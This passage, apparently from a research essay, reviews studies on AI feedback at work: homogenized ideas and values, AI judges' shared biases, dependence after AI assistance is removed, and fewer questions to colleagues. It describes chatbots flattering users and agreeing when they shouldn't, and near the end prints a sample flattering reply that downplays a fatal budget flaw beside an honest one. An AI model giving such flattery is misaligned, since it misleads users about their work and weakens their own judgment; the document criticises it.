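The results are more encouraging when people do the writing themselves. In *Partnering with Generative AI* by Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), 486 people thought of new uses for car sensors and then refined their ideas, most of them with an AI. When the AI rewrote their ideas, quality improved but diversity fell. When it gave tips, quality improved without reducing diversity, and when it asked questions, both increased. A second experiment, in which 640 people came up with product ideas, supported these findings.

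*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference among 100 people who wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who were allowed to use an AI, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves and used the AI for information or advice, or not at all. Their essays were about as varied as those of people without access. Heavy users' essays were more alike and more often took no side. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who only wanted advice may have started with more to say.

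*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports a less reassuring result. People thought of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a tyre. GPT-4o gave some of them seven ready-made ideas and others seven strategies for coming up with their own. Everyone then worked on a new object without help. Only the people who had received strategies came up with ideas that were more alike than those of people who had never had help.

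People can reuse a strategy for thinking of uses for a shoe when they think of uses for a bottle, but a specific idea for using the shoe is little help. Advice about how to approach a task may therefore have a more lasting effect than text that people copy once. All the strategies came from the same brainstorming technique, though, so a human coach who taught it to everyone might have had the same effect.

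Only one large study has looked at AI that reviews finished work, and it concerns chess. Players on the website Lichess can ask a chess program to analyse a finished game. The program rates every move and shows the best alternative. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied how the variety of openings, the first moves of a game, changed after 42 updates to the site, 24 of which concerned the analysis feature.

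Variety was 0.14 standard deviations lower in the 15 days after those updates than in the 15 days before, and 0.27 lower over 30 days. It rose after the other updates. Individual players were also more likely to repeat a recent opening if they had received more AI feedback. The narrowing doesn't seem to have been a side effect of better chess, because the AI feedback didn't improve play on average once Riedl and Bogert accounted for players' motivation.

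This evidence is useful but indirect. The researchers classified updates by whether the release notes mentioned "analysis", and their explanation assumes that these updates changed how, or how much, players used the feature. The program also shows players the best move, so it does more than judge. Chess has an agreed goal, which makes it reasonable for everyone to trust the same program, whereas a funding committee can want several different things from a proposal.

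### Do AI judges share the same values?

People's values can converge only if the judges they consult prefer similar things. Reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference suggest that AI and human judges emphasise different qualities. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers. For each paper, detection software had classified one review as written by a person and the other as written by an AI.

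The AI reviews were 136% more likely than human reviews to discuss whether others could reproduce the work, and 84% more likely to discuss whether it would work on a larger scale. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a lack of clarity and 32% more likely to comment on the research's relevance. Researchers who learned what good science is from AI reviews alone would get a somewhat different idea of it than those who learned from human reviewers, though the study doesn't show that any researchers have changed their views.

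AI judges also seem to agree with one another on matters of taste. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people and AI judges compared stories by ordinary models with stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Five versions of an AI judge preferred the reasoning models' stories in 87% to 99% of clear choices. Human readers preferred them in 58% of votes, and preferences varied widely among readers.

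Agreement among AI judges doesn't mean that they are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three AI models rated how comprehensive some legal analyses were. The models agreed with one another more than the people did (.41 versus .09, where 1 is perfect agreement), but each model's ratings matched the human consensus only weakly. The people were less divided than .09 suggests, because their ratings were usually within a point of each other on a five-point scale.

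*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that AI judges' scores were close to human scores when an answer could be checked, but differed more on subjective criteria. If the judges share a bias, averaging their opinions won't remove it. An analyst who gets the same verdict on her case from three chatbots therefore has weaker evidence than three independent opinions would give her.

The models do disagree on some subjects. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that the models had no common definition of safety and that their agreement was particularly weak on cultural sensitivity. In the invented example, r would be high for some qualities of a proposal and low for others. But some of this disagreement may be inconsistency, and erratic verdicts add variety without adding another point of view.

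### One way of criticising

Societies also differ in how they think a judge should give feedback. Sully de Luque and Sommer describe the United States as a low-context culture, in which people say explicitly what they mean and limit feedback to specific points about the task. In high-context cultures, people also take meaning from the setting, the other person's status and what that person leaves unsaid.

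A chatbot's usual answer, a list of strengths followed by a list of faults, suits the first kind of culture better. If the analyst worked in a high-context office, her manager might mention another team's excellent budget and expect her to understand the criticism. A chatbot's blunter criticism would be easier to follow, but she wouldn't learn from it how to criticise a colleague without embarrassing him.

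Sully de Luque and Sommer identify four kinds of cultural difference that could affect how people seek feedback:

- whether people keep work separate from personal relationships
- how much ambiguity they tolerate
- whether they think of themselves mainly as individuals or as members of a group
- how much status matters to them

A chatbot's default manner reflects a position on most of these. The chatbot may praise the analyst for work that her team regards as shared, or give a firm verdict where her colleagues would leave the matter open. A more indirect default would suit some societies better and others worse, so developers can't avoid a value choice by making the chatbot more polite.

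This theory dates from 2000 and concerns how people deal with other people. Nobody seems to have tested whether employees who get feedback from a chatbot start to criticise colleagues in the same way. The experiment with Indian and American writers makes this plausible, since the AI's suggestions changed how people addressed a boss in leave requests.

### How much variety is worth keeping?

For decades, employers have tried to make managers' judgments more alike. Many train managers to rate staff by a common standard, for example by having them score the same sample of work and discuss where their scores differ. This is reasonable, because an employee's bonus shouldn't depend on which manager she has.

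But each firm chooses its own standard, and its staff can argue about it. If a thousand firms train their managers separately, the managers in each firm become more alike while the firms can remain different. If people in all thousand firms use the same chatbot, it can also reduce the differences between firms, without anyone deciding that it should.

Some uniformity is useful. Every applicant for funding should know that costs must add up, and there is no harm if they all learn it from the same chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a research review, suggests that AI can improve weaker work while also making people's work more alike. That trade-off may suit routine reports, but it is worse for a committee that funds twenty projects in the hope that two will succeed, because twenty similar projects may all fail for the same reason.

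Revising with AI can make texts more alike in some ways and more varied in others. For *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), Inoshita, Omura and colleagues had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays under three different instructions. The revisions removed 70% to 78% of the variation in how the essays held together, but the range of perspectives in them grew. The depth of their arguments became more uniform under vaguer instructions and more varied under more specific ones. However, students took no part in the revisions, and another AI measured the results.

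Users can reduce homogenization. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people moved away from the AI's first suggestions as they kept working, and recovered much of the lost variety but not all of it. Switching to another company's chatbot probably helps less. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) found that different models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's. Asking the models to be more creative increased the variety only slightly.

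Personalising the chatbot could preserve more variety, but it can also make the chatbot a less useful judge. If it simply adopts each user's standard, both halves of the sum in the invented example are the user's own, so the variance stays at 4 and users learn nothing from its judgment. Real chatbots may come close to this, since giving models a profile of the user made most of them more likely to agree when they shouldn't.

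The analyst would do better to have the chatbot tailor its criteria to the committee than its praise to her. If she gives it this committee's criteria and past decisions, she and an applicant to another committee can get different advice from the same model. Applicants to the same committee will get more similar advice, but it will at least reflect what that committee wants.

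## Do people lose the ability to judge their own work?

If the analyst gives her chatbot the committee's criteria, its comments will improve and she will probably use it more. She may then find it harder to work without it. To test for dependence, someone could take the chatbot away and measure how good a proposal she writes. They could also measure how well she tells good work from bad, for example by having her rank ten old proposals that the committee has already accepted or rejected.

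The ranking helps distinguish dependence from standard drift. If a flattering chatbot has only loosened her standards, she will mark all ten proposals too high but still put them in roughly the right order. If she can no longer judge proposals, she will get the order wrong.

If a worker judges her own work less well alone than with the chatbot, that shows only that the chatbot was helping. If she does worse than similar colleagues who never had one, she has probably learned less than they did. To show that she has lost an ability, testers would also need to know how well she did before she started using the chatbot.

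### What older research predicts

*Formative Assessment and the Design of Instructional Systems* (Sadler, 1989) argues that even students with a good teacher can't improve unless they come to share roughly the teacher's concept of quality and can continuously monitor their own work. The analyst needs to monitor her own work too, because she makes hundreds of small choices while drafting a proposal, most of them before anyone comments.

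Sadler also warned that a bare grade can be counterproductive because it draws attention away from the criteria behind it. A chatbot's "8.5 out of 10" has the same weakness. The chatbot's reasons for the score are more useful, provided the user reads them.

The prediction that frequent feedback makes people dependent comes from research on how people learn movements, in which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis in 1984. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite tested a version in which feedback helps people learn when they use it to reduce their errors, but harms learning when they rely on it. Suppose a coach tells a golfer after every putt how far it missed. She can use this to correct the next putt without learning to feel what went wrong. If the hypothesis is right, she should putt better in practice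 than a golfer who gets feedback less often, but worse once the coach has gone.

Textbooks present it as a basic principle that people learn motor skills better when they get feedback less often, but the evidence is poor. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, pooled 61 papers covering 2,228 people and found no detectable effect of less frequent feedback, either during practice or afterwards. Most of the experiments were far too small to settle the matter.

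A second analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, covered 37 studies. Less frequent feedback improved performance by 0.06 standard deviations immediately after practice and by 0.21 about a day later. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Both analyses drew studies from the same two databases, so they probably share many experiments.

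Individual experiments also disagree. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people practised a balancing task with feedback on none, 33%, 67% or all of their attempts. Only the 67% group improved and kept the improvement, and no group did better than the others on a similar balancing task. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learning an unfamiliar arm movement remembered it better after feedback on every attempt than after feedback on half of them. That paper suggests the guidance hypothesis holds mainly for simple laboratory tasks. Writing a project proposal is not simple, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect frequent feedback to harm the analyst.

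Research on feedback specificity supports the narrower prediction that people whose feedback helps them avoid problems get less practice at solving them. *Feedback specificity, learning opportunities, and learning* (Goodman and Wood, 2004) found that more specific feedback helped people learn how to respond when they were doing well, but hindered them from learning how to respond when they were doing badly. This was partly because the feedback changed which situations they met during practice.

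*Feedback specificity, exploration, and learning* (Goodman, Wood and Hendrickx, 2004) found in an experiment that specific feedback improved performance during practice, but the benefit did not last or carry over to a modified task. People who received it also explored less. Goodman, Wood and Chen found that people with less specific feedback thought more explicitly about what they were doing and encountered more of the task's difficult parts.

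A chatbot that lists every fault with its correction gives very specific feedback. If these findings apply, the analyst's good drafts will stay good without the chatbot, but she will be slow to work out what is wrong with a bad one. Even this prediction is tentative because Goodman and colleagues thought that people given more specific feedback and people given less may have learned in different but equally useful ways.

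### Taking away an AI judge

Only experiments in which an AI judged people's work test the prediction directly. The largest, reported in *Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024), involved 1,625 students in ten courses who reviewed each other's work. When a review was too general or lacked detail, the AI system prompted the student to improve it. The system predated today's chatbots and relied on rules for detecting suggestions, measures of similarity in meaning, and comparisons with the student's earlier comments.

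All the students received these prompts for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned each student to spend four more weeks with the prompts, without them, with a self-monitoring checklist instead, or with both. *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that students who lost the prompts wrote shorter, less relevant reviews than those who kept them, and repeated more of their own earlier comments, but didn't spend detectably less time on their reviews.

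Darvishi and colleagues conclude that the checklist could help fill the gap but was less effective than the AI prompts, while Hedrih describes the reviews from the checklist-only group as similarly poor. The researchers detected no advantage for students who had both the checklist and the AI over those who had only the AI.

After four weeks of prompts, the students had not learned to do without them. But every student had started with the AI, so the study had no comparison group that had never used it. The students may have gone back to writing the reviews they would have written anyway, having learned little from the AI without losing any ability. The measures were also close to what the AI had been checking. A student who is no longer told when she repeats herself may do it more often and still judge other people's work well.

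Studies of AI comments on writing have also found little lasting benefit. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) describes a study in a real writing class, where feedback from GPT clearly improved students' revisions but did not help them with a new piece of writing. Similarly, the economics students whose assistants had AI suggestions revised their essays better but did no better on a later test. Neither result shows that students became worse at writing.

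### When AI hints or does the work

Other experiments found clearer harm, but in most of them the AI could do some or all of the task. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education* describes a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025) of nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. One group had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another had a version with input from teachers that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only the usual materials, such as textbooks. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

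Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked adults to solve fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5, which already had the solutions, in a sidebar. The researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half had an AI that could write, explain or check the code. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

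Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people put six objects in order using logical clues. Some could give up a small part of their score to have the AI reveal where one object belonged. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), randomly chosen students got earlier access to AI support for their homework on mathematical proofs.

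The table shows how people performed once the AI had gone.

| Experiment | What the AI did | People who had used or had access to AI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Gave answers on request | Exam grades 17% lower | No AI |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Gave hints | No detectable difference | No AI |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | Gave answers or hints | Solved 57% | Solved 74% |
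| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Gave answers or hints | Solved 71% | Solved 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote, explained or checked code | Scored about 50% | Scored about 65% |
| Wu and colleagues, cheap help | Gave part of the answer | Gained 1.32 correct objects a minute | Gained 1.95 |
| *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* | Supported homework | No detectable difference | Later access |

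Students' performance with the AI was a poor guide to their performance without it. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that during practice, Bastani's students scored 48% higher than the comparison group when using the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher when using the tutor. Yet in the exam, neither group did better than the students who had practiced without AI, although the tutor's hints prevented the harm seen with the ordinary chatbot.

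The first result from Liu and colleagues probably exaggerates the harm. They excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants who had the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before anyone could use the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

In that second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. But people chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed in other ways. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the comparison group, although neither group had help from an AI. Those 37 were therefore probably more able or more motivated, or did better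 by chance.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short a time for participants to forget how to add fractions. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and in the first experiment those who had lost the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the comparison group. Some of the harm was probably a loss of patience. The analyst may likewise still be able to check a budget herself but no longer want to, which is also part of dependence.

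The puzzle experiment shows most clearly that people can learn less without getting worse. Every group became faster at placing objects correctly, and final accuracy did not differ between groups. People with easy access to the AI improved least, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

In the programming experiment, the largest gap was in questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). Debugging is close to evaluative judgment, because a programmer has to see that the code is wrong before fixing it. People without AI had met more errors during the tasks and resolved them alone. The result fits Goodman and Wood's finding that people need practice with poor performance to learn how to respond to it.

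Shen and Tamkin also grouped the AI users by how they used the AI. Four people repeatedly had it debug or check their code, which is the closest to using it as a judge. They averaged 24% on the quiz, the lowest score of any group. The four who had the AI write everything averaged 39%, and the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and struggling people have more reason to ask for checks. Still, having an AI find and fix one's errors may teach no more than having it do the whole job.

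(The gap on the quiz is often given as 17 points. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports averages of 50% and 67%, but the paper's difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz comes to about 15.)

There is less evidence from ordinary office work. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by a different Wu and colleagues, in which AI improved people's Facebook posts, performance reviews and welcome e-mails, but people wrote no better afterwards without it. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who gave non-technical consultants AI for data science and compared it to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost the extra ability once they stopped using the AI. In both studies AI helped produce the work, so they don't show what happens to someone who writes her own proposals and uses a chatbot only for comments.

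### Do people who work with AI overrate themselves?

An analyst whose proposals have improved with a chatbot's help might think she has become a better writer. She would then have no reason to notice that she depends on the chatbot.

Several experiments suggest the opposite. The statistics students with unrestricted access to a language model underrated their unaided performance. The programmers who had used AI reported learning less than those who hadn't, and at least as a group, they had learned less.

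People can lose confidence even when an AI makes them sound better. In *The Effects of AI Assistance on Self-Promotion*, Koch, Kragl and colleagues (2026) had 600 people in China take a short logic test and write about how well they expected to do on a second one. Some then polished the text with a chatbot, which made it more positive. Those with the chatbot predicted they would answer fewer questions correctly, although the researchers had expected it to raise their confidence. They may have come to rely on outside approval, or the help may have made them feel less capable.

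Lower confidence improves an overconfident analyst's self-assessment but worsens a modest one's. The chatbot in this experiment edited a description of people's abilities rather than assessing their answers, so the result doesn't show how people respond when an AI praises their actual work.

Work done with AI help can still mislead anyone who uses it to estimate a person's ability. Wu and colleagues predicted how quickly each person would solve puzzles alone from how quickly they had solved them in the previous stage. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects a minute for people who had used the AI, or about 6% of what they then achieved, and too low by 0.15 for those who hadn't. After reading a year of the analyst's polished proposals, her manager could similarly overestimate how well she would defend one in a meeting.

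### If the judge is always available

Doing worse without AI may be acceptable if the analyst and the chatbot together do better work than she ever did by herself. Few people worry that they can't do long division without a calculator. She will probably still have a chatbot next year, and the committee funds the proposal she submits, whether or not she could have written it alone. The engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether the programming experiment proves that AI makes people slower and dumber, as many readers concluded. A low score on a quiz about a library matters less if a programmer never has to use that library without help.

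This argument works well for spelling and for adding up costs, where mistakes are easy to check and the tools are reliable. It is weaker for judging whether the case for a project is convincing, where chatbots flatter people most. The analyst needs her own judgment to give a chatbot the right criteria and to reject its bad comments. Shen and Tamkin similarly argue that programmers can supervise an AI's code only if they can recognise its errors.

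Researchers could therefore leave the chatbot in place and have it praise a budget that stops after one year, which would be a useful test alongside taking the chatbot away. If an analyst notices the problem, she is delegating sensibly, even if she would work more slowly alone. If she submits the budget without noticing, she depends on the chatbot in a harmful way, and constant access to it won't protect her.

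Delegation is also riskier for newcomers. Someone who has written proposals for fifteen years has learned to judge them and can decide which parts to hand over. A newcomer who consults a chatbot from the first day may never learn to do the parts that the experienced writer chooses to delegate. The proof students who were less confident in their ability used the AI more, and those who sent the chatbot more messages scored lower on the next exam. This suggests that the heaviest users are often the people who most need to learn, though it doesn't show that the messages lowered their scores.

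### Fading feedback and judging first

A common suggestion is to fade feedback, giving less of it as people improve. The research on movement gives this little support, and the AI studies have hardly tested it. The student reviewers lost their prompts all at once, so that experiment doesn't show whether withdrawing them gradually would have worked better. In the puzzle experiment, people asked for help about half as often when it cost nearly twice as much. Their improvement fell between that of people with cheaper help and people with none, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

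How long people worked before asking for help seemed to matter more than how often they asked. Wu and colleagues measured the share of each person's time on a puzzle that came before their first request for help. People with a higher share improved more, while the number of requests made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for this share and initial ability. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to wait, so persistent people may simply learn faster.

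Another approach is to make people judge the feedback. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting AI comments to 13,037 students. The estimated probability that students took up the comments was 26.2% when they had to choose suggestions, evaluate their relevance and discuss them with the AI, 14.1% when they only received comments, and 0.1% when discussion was optional. Students in the first group also submitted better work and were more confident in assessing it.

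The groups of students came from successive terms and were not randomly assigned, so other changes between terms may have contributed. Greater confidence also doesn't show that the students assessed their work more accurately, and they still had the AI when they submitted it. The Estonian students got similar practice by appraising a chatbot's feedback on every assignment, but Karjus and colleagues did not test whether this made them better judges.

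Rating one's own work before seeing the AI's assessment is an easy way to keep practising, but there is almost no direct evidence on whether it preserves the ability to judge that work. It doesn't prevent standards from drifting, since participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiments answered first and still took on the AI's bias.

The analyst could at least measure her own dependence. Before pasting in a draft, she could write down whether it is ready and what its three worst faults are, then work out what share of the chatbot's valid criticisms she had already found. If that share rises over a year, she is learning from the chatbot. If it falls, or if she stops writing the list, she should try a few proposals without the chatbot.

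## What is lost when colleagues are asked less often?

An analyst who lists her draft's faults before consulting a chatbot may keep her own judgment sharp. But if the chatbot replaces the colleague who used to read her drafts, she can lose benefits that a test of her judgment wouldn't measure. When she asks the colleague for feedback, he gets to know her better and sees that she wants to improve. When she asks her manager, the manager also learns what she is working on.

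### Getting to know people by asking

In the meta-analysis of workplace studies, feedback seeking was much more closely linked to building relationships (.53) than to job performance (.07). Employees who sought more feedback also did more networking (.35) and general socialising (.34).

The .53 correlation comes from only four studies of 790 people, and it doesn't show that asking for feedback creates relationships. Outgoing employees probably ask more and also build more relationships. People also find it easier to ask someone they already know, so good relationships may lead to some of the asking.

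Chow and colleagues cite an older example from Bell Labs, where in 1986 Kelley and Caplan studied why some staff performed much better than others. They found that the top performers had built networks of colleagues with whom they exchanged ideas and help, though they had expected them to be cleverer. This doesn't prove that the networks improved performance either, because colleagues may have been keener to help people who were already doing well.

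Questions also inform the person who answers them. If three analysts ask their manager how to cost staff time, he can tell that the budget template is confusing. If they all ask a chatbot, he may not find out until the committee sends back their budgets.

### How managers interpret a request

Asking can also improve a person's image. Ashford and Northcraft found this when managers read about Bob, who wanted either feedback on his presentation or a copy of an article. The table shows the managers' average ratings of him.

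| Bob's record | What they rated | He wanted an article | He wanted feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | Personal characteristics | 5.24 | 5.71 |
| Superior | Potential | 3.80 | 4.18 |
| Average | Personal characteristics | 4.28 | 4.16 |
| Average | Potential | 2.96 | 2.93 |

Asking for feedback raised Bob's ratings by roughly half a standard deviation when his record was superior. When his record was average, asking didn't help, and the small drops in his ratings could be chance. Bob went to see the manager in every version, so the benefit came from what he asked for, not just from the visit.

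Managers' reactions to the request did not detectably differ by whether Bob was their boss, their colleague or their subordinate. Whether he was new didn't matter either, which counts against the idea that newcomers risk less by asking than long-serving staff do. Ashford and Northcraft say that strong performers who avoid asking to protect their image commit a "fundamental feedback error". A private chatbot could make that error more comfortable, because the analyst still gets comments on her work and never notices what she loses by not asking colleagues.

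De Stobbeleir, Ashford and Sully de Luque (2008), in *How Is Feedback-Seeking Behavior Interpreted?*, looked at why a good record helps. They had 319 current and former MBA students imagine managing an employee named Robert who asked for feedback. They varied his record, how often he asked, and whether he asked about his strengths or his weaknesses. Respondents thought Robert was keener to improve when his record was superior than when it was average. An average record didn't make them suspect him more of trying to impress them. The more they believed he wanted to improve, the more highly they rated his character and potential.

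What Robert asked about also mattered. Participants least suspected him of managing his image when he asked about his weaknesses, occasionally if his record was average and often if it was superior. De Stobbeleir and colleagues conclude that nearly every other kind of request has some drawback for an average performer. But Robert asked for feedback in every version, so the study can't show that he would have looked better if he hadn't asked.

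The link between an employee's record and how managers interpret frequent requests for feedback may not be reliable. IEDP's *The Feedback Gamble*, a summary of the published article, reports that this link was weak and that the manager's beliefs mattered more. *Proactivity with image in mind* (De Stobbeleir, Ashford and Sully de Luque, 2010) reports that managers who think people hardly change were more likely to attribute frequent requests to a wish to look good.

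A strong analyst therefore gives up more than an average one when she takes her questions to a chatbot. IEDP advises average performers to approach several managers, so that each hears from them only occasionally. A chatbot can spare them that trouble because they can ask it about their weaknesses every day without anyone wondering why.

### What colleagues write when someone asks

In the Temple University study of about 11,000 real feedback exchanges, employees who asked for feedback got lower scores, but they were more likely to get a comment, and the comments were fuller. When they rated how helpful the feedback was, they cared less about high scores and preferred longer comments.

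The researchers think people took a request as a sign of initiative or openness to improvement, and so put more thought into their answers. They didn't randomly assign anyone to ask, but they used several statistical methods to adjust for differences between employees who ask and those who don't, which makes it more plausible that the request itself changed the response.

Anonymous comments were shorter, and Temple University reports that they depended less on whether the recipient had asked for feedback. Perhaps a colleague who signs his comments wants the analyst to see that he made an effort. If a busy colleague writes her a page, she learns that he thought the proposal, or she, was worth an hour of his time. A chatbot writes a page for anyone, so she can't infer anything from the length of its reply.

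### Do people ask colleagues less after using AI?

Chow and colleagues tested this with 248 American knowledge workers who all used AI at work at least a few times a week. Each participant read ten imaginary scenarios, eight in which they had used an AI on a task and two in which they had worked without one. For each one, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted a colleague's feedback on the task. This produced 2,444 usable sets of ratings.

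The average rating was 0.24 points lower when people had used AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, and was 0.26 for improving a draft. For finding information and for having a colleague confirm one's view of a project, the drops were too small to distinguish from chance. People still generally leaned towards asking. It made no detectable difference whether the AI had assisted with the task or done it for them.

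Researchers call such imaginary situations vignettes. Because the researchers decide who reads which version, they can attribute a difference in ratings to the details they changed.

Vignettes measure intentions rather than behaviour. Chow's participants also saw versions both with and without AI, with icons and highlighting marking the differences, so some may have guessed the study's purpose and exaggerated their answers. They typically spent 37 seconds on each vignette. The results show that people feel less need of a colleague once an AI has helped, but not that any relationship suffers. The studies of Bob and Robert have a similar limit, because a real manager knows far more about an employee than fits in a paragraph, so one request probably matters less.

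Whether people used AI privately made a bigger difference than whether they used it at all. Their ratings were 0.31 points lower after using it privately than after using it in a workspace their colleagues could see. Combined with the average drop of 0.24 points, this gives a rough estimate of a 0.39-point drop for private use and a 0.09-point drop for visible use, so most of the loss seems to come from using AI in private.

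Participants explained that a colleague who could see their exchange with the AI would already know the background and could tell that they had tried to solve the problem themselves. Neither advantage requires an AI, and working without one where colleagues could watch might have encouraged asking just as much, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers also assumed that people would use the AI openly, but an analyst with doubts about her budget may prefer not to.

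Evidence from real workplaces is similar but less systematic. Yu and colleagues, cited by Chow and colleagues, surveyed service employees in China and found that those who worked more with AI sought less help, apparently because they felt they already had what they needed. Software developers interviewed for *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity* (2026) said they increasingly consulted AI instead of colleagues. They interrupted each other less, but also had fewer discussions and learned less from one another informally.

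When Anthropic studied its own staff in 2025, many said they now went first to its chatbot, Claude, with questions they used to ask colleagues. One said that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude, but also that they asked far more questions than before. If the number of questions this person asked had doubled, colleagues would still get 20% to 40% as many from them as they used to. About half of the staff said collaboration in their team hadn't changed. These people build AI, so other workplaces may differ a good deal.

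Some of the decline in questions between colleagues would happen without AI. *Feedback Seeking Following Career Transitions* (Callister, Kramer and colleagues, 1999) tracked employees for a year after they transferred to a new job. The employees asked their peers for feedback less and less, but kept asking their supervisors as often as before. A company that sees fewer questions between colleagues after introducing a chatbot therefore needs a comparison group to tell whether the chatbot caused the drop.

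People may make up for lost contact in other ways. Chow and colleagues cite research in which employees who often worked with AI felt lonelier but helped their colleagues more, apparently because they wanted company.

### What a colleague knows

Suppose the committee invites ambitious projects in its guidelines but has never funded one that needed new staff. Nobody has written this down, and the analyst's colleague knows it only because he has watched several such proposals fail. A chatbot that reads the guidelines may encourage the analyst to ask for two new posts.

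He may also know that the finance director regards this subject as her own and will object unless someone speaks to her first. He may remember that a similar project collapsed four years ago, leaving one committee member to explain the losses. The analyst would then want to add a paragraph on what is different this time, though an outsider would see no need for it.

She could type all of this into a chatbot and get better advice, but only if she already knew it. Her colleague can mention the finance director without being asked. He can also speak to the director, or defend the proposal when someone criticises it in a meeting.

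A chatbot with access to company files might fill some of these gaps. One of the imaginary assistants in the Chow study could use internal documents, past projects and team messages, yet people were about as willing to ask a colleague after using it as after using a general chatbot. One participant said a colleague who had been through the same project "adds a nuanced context and some peer validation".

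That result only shows what people expect such an assistant to find. A real one might find the report on the failed project in seconds, even when the colleague has forgotten the details. It would probably do worse on questions about the finance director, because people tend to be careful about what they write about their bosses.

Colleagues' knowledge isn't always reliable either. A colleague may exaggerate the director's hostility because he once quarrelled with her. The analyst can allow for that if she knows him well, which is another reason to have talked to him before.

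Knowledge of this kind can also disappear if nobody asks for it. *At What Cost?* (2026) argues that when software developers each solve problems with their own AI, the team may lose its shared understanding of why it designed things as it did. The paper doesn't measure this loss, but a similar one is plausible in the analyst's office. If no one asks about the failed project before her colleague retires, the next analyst may have only the official report.

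### When fewer questions are better

Some questions aren't worth a colleague's time. Someone who explains how to format a budget table for the fifth time gains little and loses their train of thought. Management researchers use the term "collaborative overload" for when meetings and requests for help leave people too little time for their own work. Participants in the Chow study said they didn't want to bother colleagues with facts they could look up.

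But routine questions can lead to other conversations. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) cites work by Ferino and colleagues, who list fewer interruptions as a benefit of AI for developers and fewer opportunities for mentoring as a disadvantage. An interruption can also be an opportunity for mentoring. A newcomer who asks a colleague about the budget table may also hear about the finance director.

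Some people work alone, have managers who never answer, or work in offices where asking invites ridicule. For them, the alternative to a chatbot may be no feedback at all. Even available mentors aren't always better teachers than a chatbot. One senior engineer at Anthropic was sad to receive fewer questions from junior staff, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

AI could also improve the questions that people still ask each other. Chow and colleagues suggest that it could summarise the background and help people write a short, clear request. They warn against adding a colleague to a long exchange with a chatbot, because the colleague then has to read it all to find out what is being asked. The Amsterdam newcomer study's lead researcher also recommended asking AI first and a colleague second. No experiment seems to have tested whether this leads to better conversations.

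The analyst could have the chatbot check her arithmetic and tidy her summary, then ask her colleague whether anyone on the committee is likely to object. He could answer in two minutes, whereas the chatbot would have to guess. She may need to make a habit of asking him, because a draft that a chatbot has already checked can look too finished to need his opinion.

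## What should an honest AI appraisal look like?

A chatbot that calls a proposal excellent gives the analyst no reason to show it to anyone else. An honest appraisal would include what information her colleague might have that the chatbot lacks.

Suppose her proposal asks for three years of funding to replace a booking system. The summary is clear, but the budget covers only the first year, and she gives no evidence for her claim that the new system will halve complaints. She pastes in the draft and the committee's guidelines and asks what the chatbot thinks. A flattering reply might read:

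> This is an excellent proposal, and you're clearly a gifted writer. The summary is crisp and the case for the new system is exceptionally compelling. You could perhaps add a little more detail to the budget, but the committee is going to love it.

An honest one might read:

> I compared this with the committee's guidelines, and it isn't ready to submit. The budget covers only the first year, but the guidelines require costs for the whole project. The draft gives no evidence that complaints will halve, so figures from an office that already uses the system would help. The summary is clear and doesn't need changes. I haven't seen the committee's past decisions, so I don't know whether it has ever paid for new software, but someone who has sat in its meetings may know. If you listed the draft's faults before asking me, you could check which of these you missed.

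Both replies mention the budget. But "a little more detail" makes a fault that could sink the proposal sound like a matter of taste.

### What makes the second reply honest

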